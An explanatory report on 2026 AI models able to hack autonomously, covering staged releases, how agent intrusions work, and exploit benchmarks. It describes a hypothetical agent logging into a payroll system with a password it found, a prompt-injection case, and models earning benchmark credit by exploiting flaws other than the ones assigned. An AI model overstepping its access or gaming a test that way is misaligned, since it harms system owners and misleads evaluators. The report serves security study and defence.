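# AI models that can hack on their own: the cyberattack risk developers have reported to governments

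## Background: the models, the institutions and the basic ideas of hacking

In March 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, was privately warning senior US officials that its unreleased model Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year, the news outlet Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain*. According to Axios, Mythos allowed AI agents to break into corporate, government and municipal systems on their own.

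Hacking at that level used to depend on a small number of skilled people. Nearly all software contains mistakes, and some of them give a stranger a way in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced Mythos's first limited release, argued that many such flaws had gone unnoticed for years because few experts could find and exploit them, and that AI models had sharply cut the cost, effort and expertise this takes. If that is right, a shortage of skilled attackers now does little to limit the number of attacks. Developers and governments have since been trying to find out how far this is true, and for which kinds of target.

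### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has set it up, that an outsider can use to break security. For example, a town hall might have one server that runs the website where residents pay parking fines and submit planning applications, and that shares an office network with the payroll computer. If a programming mistake makes the web software carry out part of an uploaded document as an instruction under certain conditions, that mistake is a vulnerability. An administrator password that nobody changed from the factory setting is also a vulnerability, even if the code has no mistakes.

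To make use of a vulnerability, an attacker needs an exploit, which is a working method or program for triggering it. Turning the flaw into an exploit can be most of the work. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that when it tried its GPT-5.6 Sol model on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Using an exploit to get into the town hall's server without permission is an intrusion.

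A mistake that the software's maker does not know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The town hall can do little about a zero-day directly, because no fix exists. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it issues a patch, a corrected version of the software, but the town hall remains vulnerable until it installs the patch. Its only technician worries that the update will break the payments page and puts it off until after the tax deadline. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake.

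AI models have made that delay more dangerous. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that when Anthropic tested Mythos on a publicly known flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, the model produced an exploit in 31 minutes. An office that installs updates once a month can remain exposed for weeks. However, an attacker usually needs some foothold on a machine before a kernel flaw is of any use, so 31 minutes is not the time needed to break into an office.

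That is also why attackers combine flaws. The mistake in the upload page might give an intruder only the limited account under which the website runs. A second flaw, in the operating system, might turn that account into full control of the server, and a third might give access to the payroll system. Exploits joined like this form an exploit chain. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, the first version of the model that outsiders could use, built such a chain in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. The model found several vulnerabilities and combined them so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

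With a proper budget, the same town hall could install patches within days, keep payroll on a separate network, require a second proof of identity at login, and pay someone to watch for odd activity and cut it off. It would then be a hardened target, and an attacker's success against the neglected server in the back room would be poor evidence of what would happen here. Hardening reduces the number of ways in but doesn't eliminate them all. OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation as one of the most secure in the world, contained a flaw for 27 years before Mythos Preview found it. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely, which is much less serious than taking it over, and OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it.

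### What turns a language model into an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. A technician can paste in an error message and get a good explanation, but still has to type any commands themselves. The model becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it pursue a goal through many steps. At each step, the model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result as text, and the model uses that result to choose what to do next.

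Suppose the technician asks an agent to find every computer in the building that lacks the patch. The agent lists the machines and requests a version number from each. When an old machine returns an error, the agent reads it and tries a different command, without following a script written in advance. An attacker's agent runs the same loop with a different goal. The loop suits hacking, where most attempts fail, because a failed attempt sets the agent back very little and gives it more text to work from.

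One agent can also direct others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of its November models, describes engineering jobs that run for days and a lead agent that coordinates hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand.

Much of a model's hacking ability comes with general skill at programming. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model and attributes its cyber capabilities to its strength in coding and reasoning. A model that can repair a large program can also find its weaknesses, so developers probably cannot build a model with the first ability but not the second. Developers have sometimes trained models for hacking skills as well. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex, from February 2026, the first model it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft,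 access*).

### The models

Because the ability to hack is hard to remove from a model, developers have concentrated on limiting who can use it. The two most important developers here are Anthropic and OpenAI. Their strongest systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Both companies control these models and can refuse or withdraw access to them. They couldn't do this with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

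Since June 2026, Anthropic has sold the same underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has safeguards against misuse, including classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests, such as requests for help with hacking, and pass them to a less capable model. Mythos has some of those safeguards lifted, and only approved organisations can use it. Anthropic began with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then suspended access to both and later restored it. Interim versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, followed at the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Anthropic kept the same division in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

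Anthropic first gave defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and fix flaws in important software. It began with large companies, such as Amazon Web Services, Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations. By June it had about 200 partners in more than 15 countries, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported.

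OpenAI has more often released a model in stages. It offered a specialised version of GPT-5.5 to what it called "critical cyber defenders", according to Çelebi's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access program with GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went first to about 20 partners whom the US government had approved. At the time, officials were still working out how to apply Executive Order 14409, the presidential order on models with strong cyber abilities. GPT-6 Astra reached selected organisations a few days before paying customers, and OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, went to paying customers on the first day, according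 to Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Date in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April | Project Glasswing partners |
| GPT-5.5, in its Cyber version | OpenAI | Late April | Selected defenders |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | General public, with cyber safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June | Project Glasswing partners |
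| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 26 June; wider release in July | About 20 approved partners, then ChatGPT users and developers |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Selected organisations, then paying customers; strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers only |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | Paying subscribers and developers, with cyber safeguards |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | 9 November | Organisations that pass Anthropic's verification |
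| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November | Paying customers and developers, with tighter cyber safeguards |

OpenAI also grades its models' hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The two relevant levels are High and, above it, Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws, called zero-days, in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step.

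### The public bodies

Six government bodies in Britain and the United States recur in the story.

- **UK AI Security Institute (AISI):** tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and looks for weaknesses in their safeguards.
- **UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC):** advises British organisations on defending their systems and helps them through serious attacks; it is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.
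- **Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI):** evaluates AI models for the US Commerce Department and deals with developers over testing.
- **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA):** leads US civilian cyber defence and helps to secure everything from banks to power plants, in the description of Axios' *Scoop* (2026).
- **National Security Agency (NSA):** gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the most sensitive US government networks, so it has an interest both in using zero-days and in closing them.
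- **Office of the National Cyber Director:** advises the US president on cyber policy and coordinates the agencies from within the White House.

### Two routes to harm

A criminal gang could tell an agent to break into the town hall and lock its files until someone pays. This is misuse, because the gang intends the harm and uses the model for skill and labour. Misuse has already happened on a larger scale. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against roughly 30 targets around the world, according to Axios's March report.

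Suppose a contractor asks an agent to repair the payments page. The agent lacks the password for a database, finds another password in a file, and uses it to log in to the payroll computer, which it has no permission to access. The contractor did not want this, so the model has taken unauthorised action without a malicious user. Developers usually call this fault misalignment, meaning that the model's behaviour departs from what its developer and user intended. OpenAI considered both dangers when it released GPT-6 Astra. The company wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

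Misuse and unauthorised action by a model need different remedies. Vetting customers, refusing requests and closing accounts all act on the person asking. They help much less when that person is honest, or is one of the developer's own engineers testing a model before its release. Limited release, the measure that has drawn most public attention, is therefore mainly a defence against misuse. To guard against unauthorised action, a developer has to limit what the model can reach and monitor what it does. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its internal systems, monitored the full record of the models' work, and required them to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use.

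Some cases don't fit the distinction well. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it follows them. This counts as misuse because someone malicious is steering the model, even though the user is innocent. It is harder to classify an agent that takes a loosely worded request as permission to go further than the user meant. The classification then depends largely on what the user asked for and what limits the agent was given.

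### Timeline

- **Late 2025:** Anthropic discloses the first documented cyberattack that AI agents largely carried out.
- **February 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rates High for cybersecurity.
- **March 2026:** Fortune reveals that Mythos exists, and Axios reports Anthropic's private warnings to officials.
- **7 April 2026:** Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview.
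- **9 June 2026:** Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected defenders.
- **26 June 2026:** OpenAI begins a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at the US government's request.
- **7 August 2026:** OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- **27 August 2026:** More than 100 companies warn that organisations have only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Pacifici (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*.
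- **3 September 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rates Critical for cybersecurity.
- **17 November 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates Critical, eight days after Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

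## How an AI agent carries out an intrusion, and why this could be done at scale

An intruder who wants a town hall's payroll records has to survey the target, get in, gain wider access, move to the machine that holds the records, and then take data or cause damage. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reviews operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Across these operations, agents took over work from people at every stage, using familiar methods such as logging in with stolen passwords and exploiting unpatched equipment.

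### Surveying the target and getting in

Surveying means finding out who works for the target, which machines it exposes to the internet and what software they run. Most of this work is tedious, and an agent can do nearly all of the collecting. A skilled person mainly helps by judging which of a thousand results deserves a day's effort. In late August 2026, an attacker who probably spoke Russian directed hundreds of agents at PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing. The security company GreyNoise, which had been tracking the attacker's server, reported that the attacker had a list of 1,005 possible targets less than two hours after starting the project.

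Lists like this contain false findings, because a language model can describe a flaw that doesn't exist in much the same way as a real one. One Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's review had the agents' findings re-tested for working access before they went into a report. The extra test takes computing time, but a machine can run it because it only checks whether a way in works.

To get in, an intruder needs an exploit, a working password or an employee who falls for a trick. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that intruders got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025, and through deceptive phone calls in another 11%. At this stage, a skilled person knows why an exploit that worked in the laboratory fails on a real server. An agent can often replace that experience with trial and error on a test copy.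 The PaperCut attacker went from an empty workspace to control of a real victim's server in just under four hours.

Attacks that use AI don't always succeed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a criminal group that used AI to build an exploit for a zero-day in a popular administration tool. The code contained a severity score that the model had made up, and errors in the group's implementation probably spoiled the mass attack it had planned.

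### From one machine to the whole network

After gaining a first foothold, an intruder needs a second flaw or an exposed password with greater privileges to get wider access. Skilled intruders have seen many networks and recognise the common mistakes. Agents can make up for some of the experience they lack by reading an unfamiliar system's settings and documentation as they go. Anthropic found that criminals often didn't understand the networks they had entered and left the details to the model. In one case, a single stolen developer credential led to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

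An intruder moving between machines repeats the same work and has to keep track of which passwords work where and what the intrusion is for. Agents are prone to losing track because a model works from a limited amount of text at once, and early instructions and results can drop out of it on a long job. A Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's review saved target lists, passwords and standing instructions between sessions so that each session could continue the campaign.

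An AI agent may not follow its written instructions. The PaperCut attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, yet GreyNoise's tally of victims includes 20 servers in eight of those countries, including nine in South Africa and one in China. GreyNoise could not explain why. This is a serious fault in a tool for criminals who avoid certain countries to stay out of trouble with the police there.

Every step inside the network also gives defenders a chance to notice the intruder. An agent working quickly through many machines probably leaves more traces than a patient human who tries to look like an ordinary administrator. Kutscher reports that organisations found the first evidence of an intruder themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. But the median intruder had been inside for 14 days when discovered, which is far too late to stop an agent that finishes in an afternoon. Some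 attackers have also automated evasion. A Russian espionage group, for example, used agents to check whether security products recognised its tools and to rebuild any that were recognised.

### Taking data or causing damage

Agents are well suited to copying and sorting databases in bulk at the end of an intrusion. The Russian group used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen material. A person still judges what the material is worth and what the victim would pay to keep it private. Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the money-making. It also found that several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step, so the degree of automation is a poor guide to the harm.

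### Why reliability matters more than brilliance

Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, all of them must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. If each step succeeds with probability r, the whole intrusion succeeds with probability r^32. The figures below are illustrations and don't describe any particular model. The last column assumes one retry for each failed step.

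| Success rate per try | All 32 steps, one try each | All 32 steps, one retry allowed at each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 3% | about 72% |
| 97% | about 38% | about 97% |
| 99% | about 72% | over 99% |

If an intrusion takes about thirty steps, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will almost never finish without retries. Raising that rate to 99% makes it about twenty times as likely to finish, even if it never does anything cleverer than before. Even a difficult feat, such as finding a zero-day, is worth little to an attacker if the agent fails at the steps that follow. Testing an agent on a single hacking puzzle can therefore mislead, so the UK AI Security Institute also uses simulated networks in which the agent must complete the whole sequence.

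The last column assumes that the agent notices its failure and that the second try is independent of the first. A step that succeeds 90% of the time then fails only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. Attackers do build in retries. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second account of the August campaign, describes recovered files that sorted failures by type and retried them.

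An agent can also repeat whole intrusions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3 and n = 5, that is about 83%. Even the agent with a 3% chance of completing an intrusion would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once across a hundred targets.

These calculations are simplified. The 30% may mean that three in ten servers have the flaw, in which case five attempts on one patched server would all fail, though one attempt on each of five different servers would still give an 83% chance of at least one success. The steps within an intrusion also affect each other, since one working password can make the next ten steps easy. The calculations ignore detection too. If defenders noticed half of all failed attempts and permanently shut the intruder out each time, the 83% would fall to about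 46%.

In the PaperCut campaign, the agents succeeded on fewer targets at each further stage of the intrusion. They got into at least 440 servers, harvested credentials from 280 and reached deeper system secrets on 147. They gained full administrative control of only 12 victims' networks. That is under 3%, but it understates what the agents could have done, because the attacker didn't immediately follow up on every server. When the agents did take full control, it took them between five and 144 minutes.

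### The argument for scale

Axios argued in its March report that attackers can now expand by adding computing power rather than recruiting people, so one person can run campaigns that once needed a team. In one example from Anthropic's review, a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations in Europe, mostly political ones and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them.

Attackers can also use computing power to run campaigns in parallel. An attacker has to develop an exploit only once, and each additional agent can then use it at little extra cost. When the PaperCut attacker launched the full campaign, agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise could identify 395 victim organisations in 48 countries, and the break-ins took about two days.

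Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's figures for the average time between the release of a patch and the first attack using the flaw, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025. A negative number means that attackers were, on average, using the flaw before a patch existed. AI can't explain most of that fall. Kutscher did not regard 2025 as a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI, and blamed ordinary human and organisational failures for the great majority of them.

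The 2026 figures look more like the work of AI. Disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*. In those eight months, attackers exploited 141 of the year's newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. Google's researchers attributed the increase to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws, not to a surge in new zero-days. The PaperCut campaign fits that account. PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August. Four days later, the attacker downloaded it, compared the patched and unpatched versions of the software, and broke into the first victim the same day.

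An attacker may not need the patch to find a flaw. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found one from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public fix. Open-source projects usually keep a flaw quiet while they prepare a patch, assuming that a hint is not enough for someone to find it.

Meanwhile, defenders have become slower to patch flaws. In data up to October 2025, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw completely, up from 32 the year before, and had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be under attack (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). A study by the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for such flaws (Poireault, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026). In June 2026, CISA gave US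 civilian federal agencies three days to deal with the most serious ones, partly because of hackers' use of AI (Satter, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*, 2026).

However, British officials said in November that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Google's count doesn't contradict them, since it covers distinct flaws, not victims. The evidence for what one attacker can now do is stronger than the evidence for a general wave of attacks.

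### What holds attackers back

Attackers pay for computing even when an attack fails. An attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost. With a 3% chance of a $10,000 payoff, the expected return is $300. That wouldn't pay a skilled person for a week, but it might cover the cost of running an agent for that long. Anthropic similarly argues that cheaper attacks make previously marginal targets viable. Some attackers avoid the cost by stealing API keys, the credentials that charge AI use to a customer's account. The activist's campaign ran for a month on stolen keys.

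Developers can also ban accounts, as Anthropic did in several of these cases. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and one criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model without success. Bans work less well against stolen keys, because the traffic appears to come from a legitimate customer. A developer also can't ban attackers from using another company's models. The PaperCut attacker ran OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the attack did not depend on access to any OpenAI model.

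Defenders have the same tools and, in the NCSC's view, a structural advantage. They own the network, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn, and a British government pilot using AI found hundreds of possible security problems in live government systems. Older defences can still help too: a web firewall stopped at least one of the PaperCut attacks. But patches have to be installed, and AI has so far sped up finding flaws more than installing patches.

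Turning access into money also takes human work. Someone has to negotiate with the victim or find a buyer, and 69% of the ransomware victims in Verizon's data didn't pay. An attacker whose agents break into 440 servers still needs enough staff to extort 395 organisations. Criminals partly reduce this problem by specialising, with one gang breaking in and handing over to another. Kutscher reports that this handover typically took more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. An attacker with more access than it can use may therefore readily find buyers for the rest.

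### Corporate, government and municipal systems as targets

Axios listed municipal systems alongside corporate and government ones but gave no figures for them. The argument that municipal systems are especially exposed is mostly an inference from what makes any organisation easy to attack.

Old software is the most obvious weakness. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, criticised organisations of all kinds for saving money by running systems that are no longer supported. The agency expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in such technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. A large bank also has old systems, but it can pay people to isolate and watch them. A national ministry may have a specialist agency to call on and, in the United States, a three-day deadline to act under a CISA directive. That directive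 doesn't bind a town hall with one technician, who couldn't meet the deadline anyway. In 2025 the NCSC warned of a growing divide between organisations that could keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that could not, and small councils are likely to be in the second group.

Small size used to give a town of 9,000 people some protection, because skilled criminals had more worthwhile targets. Cheap agents weaken that protection, for the reason given in the $300 calculation, and shared suppliers weaken it further. Third parties were involved in nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's data, and in one of Anthropic's cases criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Towns that buy the same tax or payments software share the risk of a breach at its supplier, however well each town secures its own systems.

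The PaperCut figures match this description only loosely. Schools and other educational bodies accounted for 204 of the 440 servers, which GreyNoise thinks probably reflects who buys the product. Nine belonged to government or other public bodies, and the agents did not gain full control of any of those networks.

The consequences of an outage also depend on whose systems fail. A company loses sales, but its customers can often go elsewhere for a while. An outage at a national agency may affect far more people, but the agency is more likely to have backup arrangements and outside help. Residents of a town can't use another town hall instead. If an attack locks the town's systems, they may be unable to get a permit or a benefit payment until somebody restores them, and if the same network supports emergency dispatch or the water supply, the outage also puts people in physical danger.

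## Tests of finding and exploiting software flaws

Researchers test an AI model's ability to find vulnerabilities separately from its ability to build exploits, because a model can be much better at finding flaws than at using them. In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, which was then publicly available, was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In April, they reported that Mythos Preview was good at both.

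### Why exploits caused more alarm

Finding a flaw can help defenders as much as attackers, since the finder can report it for the software's maker to fix. Defenders have found bugs automatically for years, mainly with fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and detect crashes. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recall in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that some people feared fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but that fuzzers became a standard part of defence.

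A working exploit is less useful to defenders than to attackers, who can't do without one. It can prove that a flaw is serious, but the software's maker can often write a patch without it. Turning a published patch into a working exploit used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. A model that does this quickly leaves defenders less time to install the patch, even if it never finds a new flaw.

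Anthropic gave a similar reason for its concern. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into "primitives" and combine these into complete attacks. A primitive is a limited power over a program, such as reading memory that should be off limits.

The model also reduced the skill a person needed to exploit software flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to take over a program remotely, went to bed, and had a complete, working exploit in the morning.

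### Anthropic's April results

In the April report's best-known comparison, Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit flaws in an old version of Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had fixed them in the next version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and came close another 29 times.

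The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not distinct flaws. The test also left out the browser's process sandbox, which confines a web page's code so that an attacker who takes over the page doesn't automatically gain control of the computer. The result is strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at one difficult stage of an attack, but it doesn't show that the model could break into an ordinary Firefox user's computer.

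In a second comparison, the models also had to find the flaws themselves. Anthropic ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash it caused on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at the third level. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control over what the program does next, on ten separate, fully patched targets.

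Anthropic also had Mythos Preview look for zero-days in widely used software. Apart from the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, it found a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library that many online services use to process video. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it, although FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. Anthropic thought this flaw would be hard to exploit. The most serious old flaw Anthropic described was a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD, another operating system. With no human help after the initial request, Mythos Preview found the flaw and built an exploit that gave a stranger on the internet complete control of a server running FreeBSD's file-sharing service.

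These searches cost little by the standards of professional security work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

The model also had clear failures. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it produced no remote exploits in several thousand scans, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It succeeded against Linux nearly a dozen times, each time starting from an ordinary user's account on the machine. It also found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Its success against FreeBSD was partly luck, because the usual protections didn't cover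 that part of the code.

At publication, over 99% of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had found were still unpatched. Publishing details would have helped attackers, so Anthropic described only a few of its findings, and outsiders couldn't check the rest. For some of the others, it published cryptographic hashes, which serve as fingerprints of documents it plans to release later. Anyone can then use the hash to confirm that a document existed in April, but Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that this proves nothing about what the document contains.

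Anthropic based its estimate of thousands of serious flaws on 198 reports that its contractors reviewed by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and Anthropic extended that rate to the findings nobody had reviewed. However, it sent the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the 198 may not be typical of the rest.

### How ExploitBench and ExploitGym work

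According to Cheng and colleagues, no public test of exploit-building was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview's ability when Anthropic announced the model. Two such tests appeared in May. In both, the model starts with a known flaw and has to build an exploit for it, so neither mainly tests the ability to find flaws.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, Edge and many other programs. V8 is a hardened target, and Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for one of these flaws. Like the PaperCut attacker, the model works from the published patch for a flaw. It also receives the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw.

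ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. Lee and Brumley divide an exploit into 16 capabilities on five levels. The model has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain some control over memory inside V8's sandbox, get outside the sandbox, and finally run code of its own choosing. A program checks each capability and changes the memory addresses and secret values between rounds, so an answer that relies on a memorised address fails.

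Each model had 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. For some of the models, the table shows how many of the 41 flaws the model reached each level on in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Triggered the flaw | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
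| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models differ much less at triggering flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.7 triggered about two-thirds as many flaws as Mythos Preview but never got out of the sandbox. GPT-5.5 did use one flaw to run its own code when Lee and Brumley tried it with OpenAI's Codex software. Mythos Preview succeeded on 16 flaws in a variant where the test software prompted models to keep going, and on 21 distinct flaws in total across both variants.

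A high score doesn't mean an attack would succeed, because an attacker also has to get past security products, keep access to the machine and cope with not knowing exactly which version of the software the victim runs. Lee and Brumley measured none of this, and they warn against reading the scores as a rate of successful attacks.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers more software, with 898 tasks based on real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs and libraries, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The model receives an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs code without permission. To prove this, it must retrieve a secret string that it couldn't otherwise read. An AI judge then checks that the model used the intended flaw and not an easier one, and there is no partial credit.

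With a two-hour limit per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 on 120 and Opus 4.6 on 15. On the Linux kernel, however, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 and Mythos Preview on 12.

Many failures under these rules were still successful break-ins. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret string on 226 tasks, but 69 of these didn't count toward its official score because it used a flaw other than the one in the task. Sometimes the model found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, a model concluded that the given flaw was useless and searched for a new one. The higher count is more worrying for defenders than the official score, since an attacker can use any flaw that works.

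The main ExploitGym results also make exploitation look easier than it usually is, because Wang and colleagues switched off standard defences, such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they turned the defences back on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's number of working exploits fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. These basic defences stopped most of the exploits, but 45 is still a large number for a model working without human guidance.

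Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments with the developers' safeguards disabled, so the ExploitGym scores don't measure what an ordinary customer can get from the models. When they restored OpenAI's normal filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task.

### GPT-6 Astra's perfect score, and a harder test

ExploitBench was too easy for the best models within four months. OpenAI reported in its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 100%, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave each model five attempts at each flaw. A model earned full credit for a flaw if it ran its own code in any attempt, and otherwise earned partial credit for the capabilities it had shown. Astra therefore ran its own code at least once on each of the 41 flaws, while Sol's score includes partial credit.

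OpenAI doubted its own result because Astra could have learned about the 41 flaws in training. The flaws were public, and some were more than two years old. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on the model, describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given. Astra then recalled a different flaw in the same old version of V8 and used it to run its own code, and ExploitBench gave it full credit.

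Lee and Brumley used changing addresses to defeat models that copy a published exploit word for word, but these don't stop a model that remembers which other flaws an old program contains. Not all the successes on ExploitBench came from memory, though. On one flaw, Mythos Preview carried out an unpublished plan that Lee and another exploit-writer had once discussed and dismissed as too complicated.

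To reduce the role of memory, OpenAI rebuilt the test with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, about a sevenfold difference. OpenAI said Sol scored low partly because it kept reaching the 300-turn limit, and that it scored 11.5% with fewer limits. Using that score gives a fairer comparison, in which Astra did about 3.4 times as well as Sol.

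The rebuilt test differs from the first in several ways, any of which would lower the score even for a model with no memory of the old flaws, so the fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't show how much of Astra's first score came from memory. The rebuilt test measures how often the model ran its own code, with no partial credit, and requires the model to use the specified flaw. Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit in this way, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. OpenAI also seems to have averaged over repeated attempts instead of counting the best one, since 39.0% of 20 isn't a whole number.

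During the rebuilt test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits. OpenAI said it was reporting both to the software's maintainers. These discoveries are probably better evidence of Astra's ability than the perfect score, because Astra can't have remembered flaws that nobody had published, and OpenAI hadn't asked it to find new ones.

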